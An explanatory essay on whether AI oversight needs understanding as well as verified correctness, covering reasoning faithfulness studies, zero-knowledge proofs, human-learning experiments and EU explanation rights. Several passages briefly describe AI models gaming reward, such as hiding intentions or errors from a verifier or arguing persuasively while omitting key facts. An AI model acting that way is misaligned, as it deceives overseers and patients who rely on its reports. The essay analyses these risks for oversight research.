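A readable solution may not describe how the model found its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) test separately whether a model uses its written reasoning and whether that reasoning is enough for someone else to work out the answer. For the first test, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and make the model answer at once. If this makes no difference to the answer, the model had settled on it before writing the reasoning. For the second, they remove the answer from the reasoning and ask another model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. If the two guesses agree, the reasoning counts as sufficient.

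Researchers trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle with rewards for right answers. In 19 of them, the model came to rely less on its written reasoning, and in 17, it became harder for a language model to recover the answer from that reasoning. On puzzles where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer with no written reasoning did about as well. Adding a reward for either measure generally improved both, with no clear loss of accuracy. Training can therefore make reasoning both easier for others to use and more important to the model's own answer. But the reasoning may still leave out steps that a language model doesn't need to recover the answer.

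Kim and Lee's translations would fail the first test, because the translator receives the answer before it starts writing. A translation could still accurately report the solver's work, and the translator is instructed to use the same reasoning. But the reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score, so a completely different argument for the same answer could receive the same reward.

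This often doesn't matter in mathematics, because a valid proof establishes a theorem no matter how its author found it. But it would matter to the physician who asked about the two blood-pressure drugs. A translator could argue for drug A without mentioning the patient's weak kidneys and still earn its full reward if the verifier found the argument convincing.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They distinguish legibility from explainability, which means giving an account of the model's own reasoning, and they argue that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. They also see a reason to keep the solver's draft separate from the translation. Training a model's reasoning to satisfy a verifier might teach it to hide its intentions, whereas using a translator puts no such pressure on the solver. An overseer could then use the translation to check the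 answer and the draft to investigate how the solver reached it. But the solver is trained only to give right answers, and Yu and colleagues found that such training often makes a model rely less on what it writes.

### What the contractors were not asked to do

Kirchner and colleagues' contractors judged solutions faster and more accurately, which showed that the solutions had become easier to check. The researchers did not ask the contractors to solve a new problem afterwards or to predict where the model would go wrong next.

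The study was designed to prevent learning from influencing the results. Each contractor worked for at most four hours, partly so that practice would not affect their performance, and never found out which judgements were right. Most adults can already solve grade-school problems, so the contractors had little to learn from the solutions.

The prover's instructions told it to maximise the user's understanding. But its reward depended only on whether the answer was right and how highly the verifier scored the solution, so a solution that taught the reader something received no more reward than an equally convincing one that didn't. To find out whether the contractors had learned anything, the researchers would have had to take the solutions away and give them new problems.

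## How to tell whether understanding has been transferred

Testing the contractors on new problems would have shown what they could do after reading the solutions, but they might have done just as well after hearing only which answers were right. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers first have to decide what counts as learning from it, and cryptographers and philosophers have different ideas about that.

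### What a verifier can newly compute

Cryptographers distinguish knowledge from information. Kun (2016), in *zero knowledge definitions and theory*, describes information as the number of essential bits in a message. Whether the message gives the receiver knowledge depends on what she could have computed without it. The prime factors of a large number N contain no new information for someone who has N, because N determines them, but they still give her knowledge, because she had no fast way to find them. A list of a thousand coin tosses contains a thousand bits of information but gives her no knowledge, because she could have tossed a coin herself.

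*Proofs and algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, opens with a remark by Goldwasser: "Let's not try to define knowledge, but try to define zero-knowledge." The definition therefore covers only the case where the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

In *Epistemic Lessons from Computer Science*, the philosopher Bledin (2007) uses a cat and a mouse to illustrate the special meaning of "nothing" here. The cat wants to prove that a path connects the north and south gates of his maze without showing the path. He drops the mouse at a random spot, the mouse names one of the gates at random, and the cat leads him there. If no path connected the gates, the cat could reach only one of them from any given spot, so repeated successes convince the mouse, just as Alice's right answers convinced Bob.

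The mouse has also learned some routes, which might by luck join up into a path through the maze. But he could have learned routes of the same kind by walking in from a random gate, wandering for a while and turning back. Bledin therefore says the mouse gains no knowledge he could not have acquired by himself, which is weaker than saying he gains none.

Bledin developed these ideas in *Challenging epistemology* (2008). According to a review of the essay, he concludes that interactive zero-knowledge proofs are not mathematical proofs, and that the lessons drawn from them about mathematical knowledge, such as that a proof is simply whatever persuades people, are either already familiar or misleading. On this view, the mouse is right to be convinced but doesn't have a proof in the mathematician's sense.

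### Whether one person can tell another why

Philosophers usually expect someone who understands why something happened to be able to do more than name the cause. Suppose a woman hears that faulty wiring burned down her neighbour's house, but doesn't know how wiring could start a fire. She can repeat the cause, but she can't tell which faults in her own house are dangerous. The philosopher Alison Hills says that understanding requires the ability to draw conclusions in a new case. Someone who understands that a heavy brick broke a window can infer that a raindrop would not have broken it.

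Philosophers disagree about whether people can pass on understanding by testimony, as they can pass on facts. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, quotes Myles Burnyeat, who thought they could not. In Burnyeat's example, a schoolboy can accept on his teacher's word that certain statements prove a theorem, but he has to see for himself how they fit together. Hills adds that understanding is an ability, and that people rarely acquire abilities such as swimming just by listening or reading.

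Grimm compares understanding, on this view, to a corkscrew that arrives in pieces, so the receiver has every part but may not manage to put them together. He objects that the usual examples, such as quantum mechanics, are all difficult, while everyday life is full of easy ones. If someone asks why you are late and you answer "Traffic," they understand. When Grimm heard on a London station platform that an ill passenger had delayed his train, he understood why it was late, and so did everyone else there.

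Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, also argues that understanding can be passed on. He agrees that people who understand something can usually explain it and answer questions about similar cases, but he thinks these abilities result from understanding. For example, a person can predict what a climate policy would do because she already understands why the climate is changing. He also argues that some abilities don't need practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches a way to test meat by touch that anyone can use the first time after hearing it. The muscle under the thumb feels like rare meat when the thumb touches the index finger, and firmer as more fingers touch the thumb.

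Hazlett thinks sceptics picture testimony too simply, as a speaker stating a fact and the hearer believing it. Explaining often involves comparisons, examples and questions from the hearer. If that counts as testimony, testimony can pass on understanding.

Researchers can measure understanding without settling this dispute. Hills thinks understanding consists of abilities and Hazlett thinks it produces them, so both would expect a person who understands to do better on new cases. But their views suggest different advice for people who write explanations. If Burnyeat and Hills are right, a reader will often need to work on the problem herself, however good the text is.

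Grimm's examples are easy partly because the listener already has most of the background knowledge. Everybody knows that traffic slows a journey. A physician who hears that a patient's weak kidneys rule out a drug can apply the point to her other patients, while a layperson may learn only that this patient shouldn't take this drug. The result of testing an explanation therefore depends on who reads it.

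### A textbook can be zero-knowledge

The cryptographic and philosophical notions can conflict completely. Suppose a pupil asks an AI system for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers. It answers 2,500 and explains the sum using squares made of dots. One dot is a square, three more dots along two of its sides make a 2-by-2 square, five more make a 3-by-3 square, and so on, so the first 50 odd numbers make a 50-by-50 square.

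A short program could print this explanation for any number of terms, so a verifier who can run fast programs could have produced it alone. That makes the explanation formally zero-knowledge. But the pupil may now be able to add up the first 80 odd numbers in her head, which she couldn't do before.

A protocol can teach the verifier an entire branch of mathematics and still be zero-knowledge. If the prover sends the same textbook before every proof, a simulator can store a copy and send it too. The definition treats anything a fast program could write as something the verifier already had, even if she has never seen the program.

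The opposite happens with the 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone who receives the file gains a lot of knowledge in the cryptographic sense, because she can now prove the theorem to others. But if she reads none of it, she is no better at answering any other question about whole numbers.

Zero knowledge concerns what the verifier can compute about the specific claim she is checking, such as the factors of a particular N. A test of understanding has to include questions about something other than that claim.

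### Comparing readers with people who hear only the verdict

Zero knowledge still suggests how to design such a test. A simulator is given only the claim and the fact that it is true, so comparing its output with the real conversation shows what else the prover revealed. With people, a control group told only that the AI system's answer is correct can take the simulator's place.

1. Researchers assign people at random to two groups and show both groups the same problem, the system's answer and the verdict that the answer is correct.
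2. One group also reads the explanation. The other group gets the same amount of time to think.
3. The researchers take everything away, including the AI system, and both groups answer new questions.

The amount of understanding transferred is then

$$T=\bar{s}_{\text{explanation}}-\bar{s}_{\text{verdict}},$$

where each term on the right is a group's average score.

Suppose researchers give 200 physicians a diagnostic tool's answers to several hard cases, and half of the physicians also read its explanations. Each physician then diagnoses ten new patients alone. If those who read the explanations get 62% right and the others get 55%, T is 7 percentage points.

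If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference is

$$20\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}}\approx 2.8,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 12.5 points. With only 20 physicians in each group, the standard error would be 6.3 points, and a difference of 7 could easily be chance.

Suppose the physicians had averaged 48% on a similar test beforehand. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the explanations with a gain of 14 points. But the verdict-only group would also have gained 7 points. Some of that gain might come from practice, and some from physicians who learned that a surprising diagnosis was right and worked out the reason themselves.

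### Questions that a memorised answer won't pass

The result is informative only if the questions are well chosen. If all ten new patients have the same disease as the ones in the explanations, a physician can score well by diagnosing it every time. Half of the patients should therefore look similar but have a finding that rules the disease out. The invented scores below show why this matters.

| Group | Patients with the disease | Similar patients without it | Average |
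|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Explanation, first possible result | 80% | 44% | 62% |
| Explanation, second possible result | 68% | 56% | 62% |

T is 7 points in both results. In the first, the explanations mainly made physicians more inclined to diagnose the disease, including in patients who didn't have it. Physicians got better at telling patients with the disease from those without it only in the second result.

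Other questions could be about what would follow if one fact changed, such as whether the diagnosis would stand if a blood test had come back normal. Some should leave out a fact that matters, so that the right response is to order another test. A physician who knows which facts the diagnosis depends on can notice that one is missing, but one who has memorised a typical case may not. At least some of the questions should come days later, since people can remember a rule for a few minutes and then forget it.

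The AI system must not see the questions in advance, or it could put the answers in its explanation. The questions must also be hard enough for these readers. Grade-school problems, for example, would have been too easy for OpenAI's contractors.

Understanding why a diagnosis is right is different from understanding why the tool gave it, and an overseer may need both. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that a model can learn a misleading pattern and an explanation can describe that pattern accurately. A physician who learned from that explanation would get better at predicting the tool's output but might get worse at diagnosing patients. To test whether she could catch the tool's mistakes, researchers should therefore ask her both what diagnosis the tool will give a new patient and whether it will be right.

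### Learning school mathematics from a language model

The experiments closest to this test come from research on teaching. In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people practised high-school maths problems with different kinds of help and then answered similar problems without help. During practice, some saw only the correct answers, like the verdict-only group, while others also saw explanations from GPT-4.

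EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, a blog post from an education company, describes the first experiment. The 1,202 participants each did two practice problems, played a game for one minute and then did two test problems. Half had to attempt each practice problem before seeing any help, while the other half saw the help first.

People who read explanations did better on the test than people who saw only answers. The gain was largest for those who tried the problems first, which fits Burnyeat's view that learners must do some of the work themselves. But those who read the explanation before trying anything also gained, so the work was not essential. Kumar and colleagues attribute the gains to people adopting the methods they were shown. According to EdTech Evolved, 51% of those who saw GPT-4's ordinary explanations used its methods on the test, while 72% of those who saw only answers guessed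 or used some other method.

This is good evidence that a language model's explanations can teach people something a verdict can't. It is weaker evidence of understanding, since the test problems resembled the practice problems and came a minute later. In one type of problem, people had to find the average speed of a journey with several stages. A learner can solve it by applying "distance equals rate times time" to new numbers, without knowing when averaging the speeds would be wrong.

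In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues showed some people explanations with arithmetic mistakes and wrong final answers. Those people learned less than people who read correct explanations but more than people who saw only the correct answers. People can therefore learn something useful from an explanation even if an overseer should reject its conclusion.

Mistakes sometimes do more harm. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified buildings by architectural style with help from an AI system. Incorrect explanations left them worse at the task when they later worked alone. This may be because readers learn the false reason for calling a building Gothic, whereas a slip in arithmetic can leave the method intact.

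*Practice Less, Explain More* (2026) used questions that are harder to answer by rote. Its 92 participants practised calculus problems and had to retry each one until they got it right. A control group of 29 did only this. Another 35 also picked the reason for each answer from a list, and the remaining 28 wrote out the reason and got comments from a language model. Some of the later questions asked whether a function made of two pieces was differentiable at a given point but left out a slope needed for the answer, so the correct response was "Not enough information".

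The groups did not differ in their scores on the final quiz. But on the questions with missing information, writing out reasons with the model's help improved explanations by 11.9 points. A researcher who looked only at quiz scores would have concluded that the extra help did nothing. With about 30 people in each group, the study was also too small to rule out a modest gain in quiz scores.

Other attempts failed, including one reported in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025). The goal was to meet a standard under which a learning system must also teach people what it has learned and measurably improve their performance. The system learns rules as short logical programs, and a language model turns these into plain English. People who received the explanations during training did no better than others in any of three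 related domains.

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), some people got a language model's answers to problems, some got its advice on how to approach them, and some got no help. The answer group did best while they had the answers. Once everyone worked alone, the answer group did about as well as the people who had never had help. The advice group seemed to do worse than the answer group, although a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two kinds of help were equally good. Comparing advice with answers resembles comparing an explanation with a verdict, and T would be negative here.

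### Four grandmasters and a chess program

School mathematics is a modest test because many people could have taught it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people something that perhaps no person knew. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player.

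The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from the lines it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and collected chess positions in which the concept seemed to guide the program's choice. Then they tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the rest because they were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human games.

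In one position, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted its opponent to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance had weakened the opposing king's defenses just enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen a few moves later and come out ahead.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Then they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, with no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

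| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which understates the uncertainty. If each concept counts as one observation, the scores imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is probably still real, but its size is very uncertain.

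The cause of the gain is also unclear. No grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, or saw only its first move without the rest of the plan. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think players this strong already do so. They did run a comparison on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from positions chosen to illustrate it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The same comparison with people would take many more hours of grandmasters' time, but it could use strong club players instead.

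The grandmasters also saw only concepts that had passed the teaching stage, so their results are weak evidence about the many that hadn't. A person who learned the bishop manoeuvre from examples might use it without being able to say why it works. Schut and colleagues themselves found it hard to state what the positions for one concept had in common.

### Predicting an AI without knowing its rule

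Baer and colleagues asked 200 participants for a prediction and a reason. The participants saw jagged curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A curve's class depended on whether it had an added peak or an added valley, but random bumps of similar size made this feature hard to spot. Coloured highlighting showed which part of the curve the AI had used.

The researchers varied how much of the highlighted area covered the right part. Participants practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's classification after each one. They then predicted, without feedback, how the AI would classify 20 more, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. They also described in their own words what they thought it based its classifications on.

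| Highlighting on the right part | Predictions correct | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drop from 100% to 85% could be chance, but the drop to 70% was clear. Below that, accuracy hardly changed, because almost everyone was already close to guessing. Faithful explanations helped but were far from enough. Even with perfect highlighting, some people predicted very well and others were still close to guessing.

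Of the 23 people in the first group who predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of the other 11 may have known the pattern but been unable to put it into words. Others may have learned to read the highlighting without forming a correct idea of the AI's rule. An overseer who did the same would do well on ordinary cases, but her mistaken idea of the rule could lead her to misjudge an unusual one.

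This differed slightly from the test described above because the highlighting stayed on the screen while people made their predictions. The scores therefore combine what people had learned with what they could still get from the highlighting. The study also had no group that practised on plain curves and was told only the AI's classifications, so Baer and colleagues can't say whether the poor highlighting was merely useless or drew attention away from the right part of the curve.

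The researchers also asked participants whether they understood how the AI worked. With perfect highlighting, 59% agreed that they did. In the two groups with the worst highlighting, whose predictions were little better than chance, 40% and 37% still agreed.

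## Whether oversight should demand understanding as well as correctness

A program can often check a proof in seconds, but understanding takes teaching and testing, so overseers need good reasons to require understanding as well as correctness. Some researchers think a sound check is enough. Others want someone to understand the answer too, so that people can notice when a system has proved the wrong claim, repair a check that fails, handle new cases, or contest a decision that affects them.

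### Proof instead of understanding

In SoTA Letters' *Proofs, Not Prayers*, Max von Hippel proposes giving an AI system a task, such as building a calculator app, and requiring it to prove that the result is reliable and has no security holes. A program like Lean then checks the proof. He calls this scalable formal oversight, which also includes software that monitors an AI system as it works and blocks actions that break its access rules.

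Nobody has to understand the app's code or trust the system that wrote it. Von Hippel prefers this to training models to refuse harmful requests, because the same request can be harmful from one person and useful from another. A model can't tell an engineer testing a bank's security from a criminal posing as one to break in, but a proof about a finished app doesn't depend on who asked for it.

Von Hippel accepts that the method covers only what people can prove or disprove. It wouldn't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, or a company from using flawless software for something that makes money but endangers everyone else. It also costs more than having no safeguards.

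Fok and Weld (2023) take a similar view in *In Search of Verifiability*. They looked at experiments where an AI system recommends an answer and a person decides. They argue that an explanation improves the decision only if it helps the person verify the answer, and that it hardly matters whether it faithfully describes the system's reasoning.

In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI system highlights a path through a maze to show that the exit can be reached from the entrance. Following the path is much quicker than solving the maze, and it settles the question regardless of how the system found the path. If the path runs through a wall, though, another path may still exist. One path is also not enough to show which of three exits is closest. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, although a person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

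Suppose a person can always tell whether the system's answer is right. She accepts the right answers and solves the other problems herself. If the system is right with probability a, she is right with probability h when working alone, and their mistakes are unrelated, then together they are right with probability

$$a+(1-a)h.$$

In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person is right 80% of the time and an AI system only 10%. Together they are right 82% of the time, so even a very inaccurate system helps a little if the person can check its answers.

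Their survey covers 29 experiments, counting each task in a study separately. They judged that the explanations let people verify the answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw just the AI's recommendation and its confidence also did better than either the person or the AI alone.

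This pattern is striking, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis also cast doubt on one of the five successes, the 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues.

Fok and Weld also limit their claim to single decisions. They set aside finding faults in a system, auditing it and learning from it, and suggest that explanations may be more useful for these purposes. Their evidence is therefore a reason for an overseer making a single decision to prefer an answer she can check over an account of the system's reasoning, but it doesn't show that nobody needs to understand the system.

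Many decisions also can't be verified when people make them. For example, nobody can be sure whether a prisoner will commit another crime, because that depends partly on future events. In such cases Fok and Weld recommend relying on whoever is more likely to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, she should accept the AI's answer, and this policy is right even in the rare cases where the AI is wrong. But she needs to know that the AI's record comes from cases like the one she is deciding.

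### What better checks can replace

A system can prove exactly what people asked for and still give them something they don't want. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts lists, and requires a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass.

A reader who understood the program would see the problem, but so would anyone who tried it on the list 3, 1, 2. The user could then add a requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. A second AI system could search more thoroughly for results that meet the stated requirements but might look wrong to the user. She would have to understand the claim and judge the examples, but she wouldn't have to understand the code or the proof.

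This works only if she can recognise a bad result. A treatment plan that ignores a rare drug interaction will look fine to a physician who has never heard of the interaction. She can't add the missing requirement herself, so she needs either a check designed by someone better informed or enough medical knowledge to question the plan.

Understanding also matters when a check breaks. To fix the bugs that Trail of Bits had exploited, Google needed people who knew how its checking program worked. But an organisation can prepare for such failures without understanding every answer it accepts, for example by keeping the previous version of its software and returning to it when something goes wrong.

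It can also run two checkers written by separate teams. If each misses one false claim in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But the failures won't be independent if both teams work from the same mistaken list of requirements. Returning to an earlier version helps only if someone notices the problem in time and the damage is reversible.

After a failure, someone has to decide what to change. An AI system could propose a repair, but the organisation would have to judge it without relying on the check that had just failed, so it needs a few people who understand the checker and the most important parts of the system. This is much less demanding than requiring every overseer to understand every answer.

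People also apply what they understand to new cases. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera whose automatic exposure is usually accurate but can go wrong in unusual scenes such as snow. Experienced photographers recognise these scenes and override the automatic exposure. The manufacturer could add a snow detector so that photographers wouldn't need to know about the problem, but it can add detectors only for problems that someone has already noticed.

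When a check takes little effort, people can run it again for each new case. If the hospital had required a check for every prescription change, the patient who switched from drug A to drug B would have been safe even though his physician didn't understand the original choice.

Checks are a poorer substitute for understanding when nobody knows in advance what the new cases will be. Lean can confirm a new theorem once someone has stated it, but it doesn't suggest which theorem to try. Aaronson hopes mathematicians will find further uses for OpenAI's proofs, and those uses would have to come from people who understand the ideas, or from another AI system.

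### What understanding costs

A program can repeat a check millions of times, but each person has to learn for herself. If a hospital's tool makes 300 recommendations a day and each takes a physician ten minutes to understand, physicians need 50 hours a day to understand them all. Recchia and colleagues found that more effort doesn't guarantee a better result.

Understanding takes less time per decision when people can reuse what they learn. A physician who spends ten hours learning why a tool misreads one kind of scan can use that knowledge for the rest of her career. She may never again need the argument for a single diagnosis, even if it took her only ten minutes to follow.

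Requiring understanding can also make decisions less accurate. Training a model to write checkable answers can reduce its accuracy, which is the legibility tax, and people may reject correct answers because they can't follow them. Suppose the tool is right 85% of the time and the physician 45%, and the hospital lets her use its diagnosis only when she understands it. If she understands half of its diagnoses, her patients get the right one

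$$0.5\times 0.85+0.5\times 0.45=65\%$$

of the time, compared with 85% if she had accepted them all. The loss would be smaller if the diagnoses she couldn't follow were more often wrong.

Some answers may be too complex to teach. Schut and colleagues couldn't teach most of AlphaZero's candidate chess concepts even to a weaker version of the program. Requiring people to understand every answer would exclude any they couldn't learn to understand in a reasonable time, however useful.

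Requiring explanations may also produce only a feeling of understanding. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people put more trust in a recommendation just because it came with an explanation, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. An organisation that asks for an explanation with every answer but never tests what its overseers have learned could therefore end up with less careful overseers.

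Finally, an explanation can expose information that its owner has good reason to protect. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 lawsuit by TargetSmart, a data company that advises Democratic campaigns in the United States. An investment firm said it was interested in funding a partnership or merger and asked about the business, so TargetSmart showed it confidential material, including the code behind two products. According to the complaint, the firm represented TargetSmart's main competitor and passed the information on, despite having agreed to keep it secret. Such an agreement lets a company seek damages after a leak but doesn't prevent one.

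### Secret programs and the right to an explanation

Governments face a similar problem with the programs they use to make decisions. If a tax office publishes the program that selects returns for audit, tax evaders can change their returns to avoid an audit. If the office keeps the program secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials follow it. Bamberger and colleagues, including Shafi Goldwasser, propose that agencies use zero-knowledge proofs to let outsiders verify such programs without seeing them. In 2017, Kroll and colleagues had already included such proofs in a set of tools for holding algorithms to account.

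The tax office could use the idea as follows.

1. Before any returns arrive, it publishes a commitment to its program, so that it can't change the program later.
2. When the program selects a return, the office sends the taxpayer a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program made this choice.
3. If an overseer asks whether the program has some property, such as never using a taxpayer's religion, the office proves that too.

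If a tax office had to give a zero-knowledge proof that it had applied its program to each return, an official could no longer audit a personal enemy and blame the program. But the proofs don't show that the program is reasonable. Suppose it selects everyone who gives more than a tenth of their income to charity. A generous taxpayer would receive a valid proof that the office had applied its program to her return, but she wouldn't know that her gifts were the reason she was selected. So she couldn't argue that the rule was unfair, or point out that the office had recorded one of her gifts twice. An overseer could ask for a proof that the program ignores charitable gifts, but only if he thought to.

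In this case a better check can't fully replace an explanation, because the taxpayer may want to challenge the rule itself. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a company owes someone in her position. A phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a mobile phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she couldn't be relied on to pay.

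Austria's data protection authority ordered the credit company to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company replied that this was a trade secret. It had told CK that it weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. It had also given her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the decision to refuse her.

The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation is mainly meant to let her give her point of view and contest the decision, which she can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be short and clear enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

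Under the standard summarised in the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must provide an accurate and legible explanation, but nobody has to test whether the person has understood it.

The company can't refuse simply by calling something a trade secret. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret. Instead, the company must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much CK may see. So an official may see the whole method while the person affected gets only a short account of it.

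A zero-knowledge proof could make that short account more trustworthy. Suppose the company had committed to its formula before it assessed CK, and now tells her that she would have passed if she had changed phone companies two fewer times. That is an exact claim about a program, so the company could prove it without revealing the formula. CK would then have a reason she could dispute and a guarantee that it was true. She should also be able to choose some of the changes to test, because the company could otherwise give her a true but unimportant reason. But each answer would reveal a little about the formula, so the company couldn't answer unlimited questions and still keep it secret.

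The same method could solve another problem in the case. An expert for the Vienna court wanted CK to receive a year's worth of scores from the same calculation so that she could check what the company told her, but those scores might expose other people's data. The company could instead prove that a single committed formula had produced them all. A judge weighing CK's interests against the company's may still need to see the formula, because the proof wouldn't show how valuable the secret was or whether the formula used something it shouldn't.

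CK's right comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a similar right for decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

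In an Austrian legal opinion, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) conclude that Article 86 reaches further than the older law. It can apply even when a human official makes the final decision, if the AI system's output could substantially influence the result. It covers credit scoring, hiring, school admissions and emergency triage, among other uses. It doesn't cover ordinary medical diagnosis, so the physician's patient probably couldn't rely on it.

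BEUC, a European consumer organisation that had campaigned for this right, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation should help people recognise when a decision has violated their rights. It should therefore include the system's purpose and the specific data it used. The tax office's proof that it had followed a secret program would fall well short of that.

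Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems that summer, but Article 86 isn't among the exceptions in the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk. For the systems that Article 86 covers, those rules apply only from 2 December 2027, so people may find it hard to use the right before then.

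Many existing systems may remain exempt even after that date. The amended Act generally covers a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that keeps using an unchanged credit-scoring system might therefore owe its customers no explanation under Article 86. If the decision was fully automated, they would still have the right that CK used.

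### Three decisions compared

A code change, a medical recommendation and a rule for training a new model differ in how fully and exactly people can specify what matters, and in how easily they can undo a mistake.

| Decision | What verified correctness adds | What legibility adds | What transferred understanding adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine code change | Nearly all the assurance needed | A chance to spot side effects | Quicker repairs later |
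| Medical recommendation | Assurance about the dose and known interactions | A chance to catch wrong facts, and reasons the patient can question | Better decisions when the patient's condition changes |
| Rule for training the next model | Assurance that the developer followed the rule | A chance to see which behaviour the rule rewards | Better predictions of how the model will behave in new situations |

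Suppose an AI system rewrites the software that adds up a shop's invoices to make it faster, and proves that the new code gives the same total as the old code for every possible order. The old code has worked for years, so the proof covers almost everything the shop cares about. A programmer who read the change might notice that the new code also saves customers' addresses in an unprotected file, which a proof about totals doesn't rule out. But the shop could require every future change to come with a proof that it saves nothing the previous version didn't.

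If something still goes wrong, the shop can return to the old code within minutes, so making a programmer understand every change in advance would waste time. But the shop does need someone who can learn the code when it has to be repaired, and this could take a long time after a thousand changes that nobody has studied. The shop might ask a programmer to study the most important parts once a year instead of approving each change.

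Nobody can give a similar proof that a drug is the best treatment for a particular patient. But a program can check that the dose is within the approved range and that the patient takes no drug listed as interacting with it. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and these checks catch 30 of the errors. Of the 970 recommendations that pass, 70 are wrong, or about 7%.

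The physician now reads the tool's reasons. In one case she sees that it has used another patient's kidney results. Suppose she catches 20 errors this way but also rejects 10 good recommendations. She then accepts 940, of which 50 are wrong, or about 5%. Reading the reasons is worthwhile if the harm from 20 wrong treatments outweighs the harm from rejecting 10 good ones and the time she spends. These numbers are invented, so a hospital should measure how well its own physicians catch errors and how often they reject good recommendations before relying on their review.

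What she has learned helps when a patient's condition changes. If she knows that weak kidneys ruled out drug B, she will also be cautious about other drugs that strain the kidneys. A check on every new prescription would catch many of the same mistakes, so the extra value of her understanding lies in cases the check doesn't cover. The patient may also need to know the main reason for the treatment to agree or object to it, but he doesn't need to learn to diagnose anyone else.

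Suppose an AI developer's current model proposes a rule for training its successor that rewards an answer whenever a checking program finds no error in it. The developer can verify that its software follows this rule, and it could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a regulator of this without revealing its training data. But both mainly want to know whether the new model will behave well, and nobody can yet state that precisely enough to prove it.

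If researchers can understand the rule, they can see that it rewards a model for hiding errors from the checking program as well as for avoiding them. To predict how often the new model will hide errors, and in which situations, they also need to understand how such rewards change a model during training. They could test their understanding by predicting the results of training small models under several versions of the rule. If their predictions were no better than those of colleagues who knew only that the rule had passed its checks, they would have little reason to trust their explanation of the rule.

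Understanding also takes less time per question here than in the hospital. If ten researchers each spend 160 hours studying the rule and the new model then answers ten million questions, they spend about 0.6 seconds per question. A mistake could also be much harder to undo than a bad code change, because the new model might help train and check its own successor before anyone noticed it.

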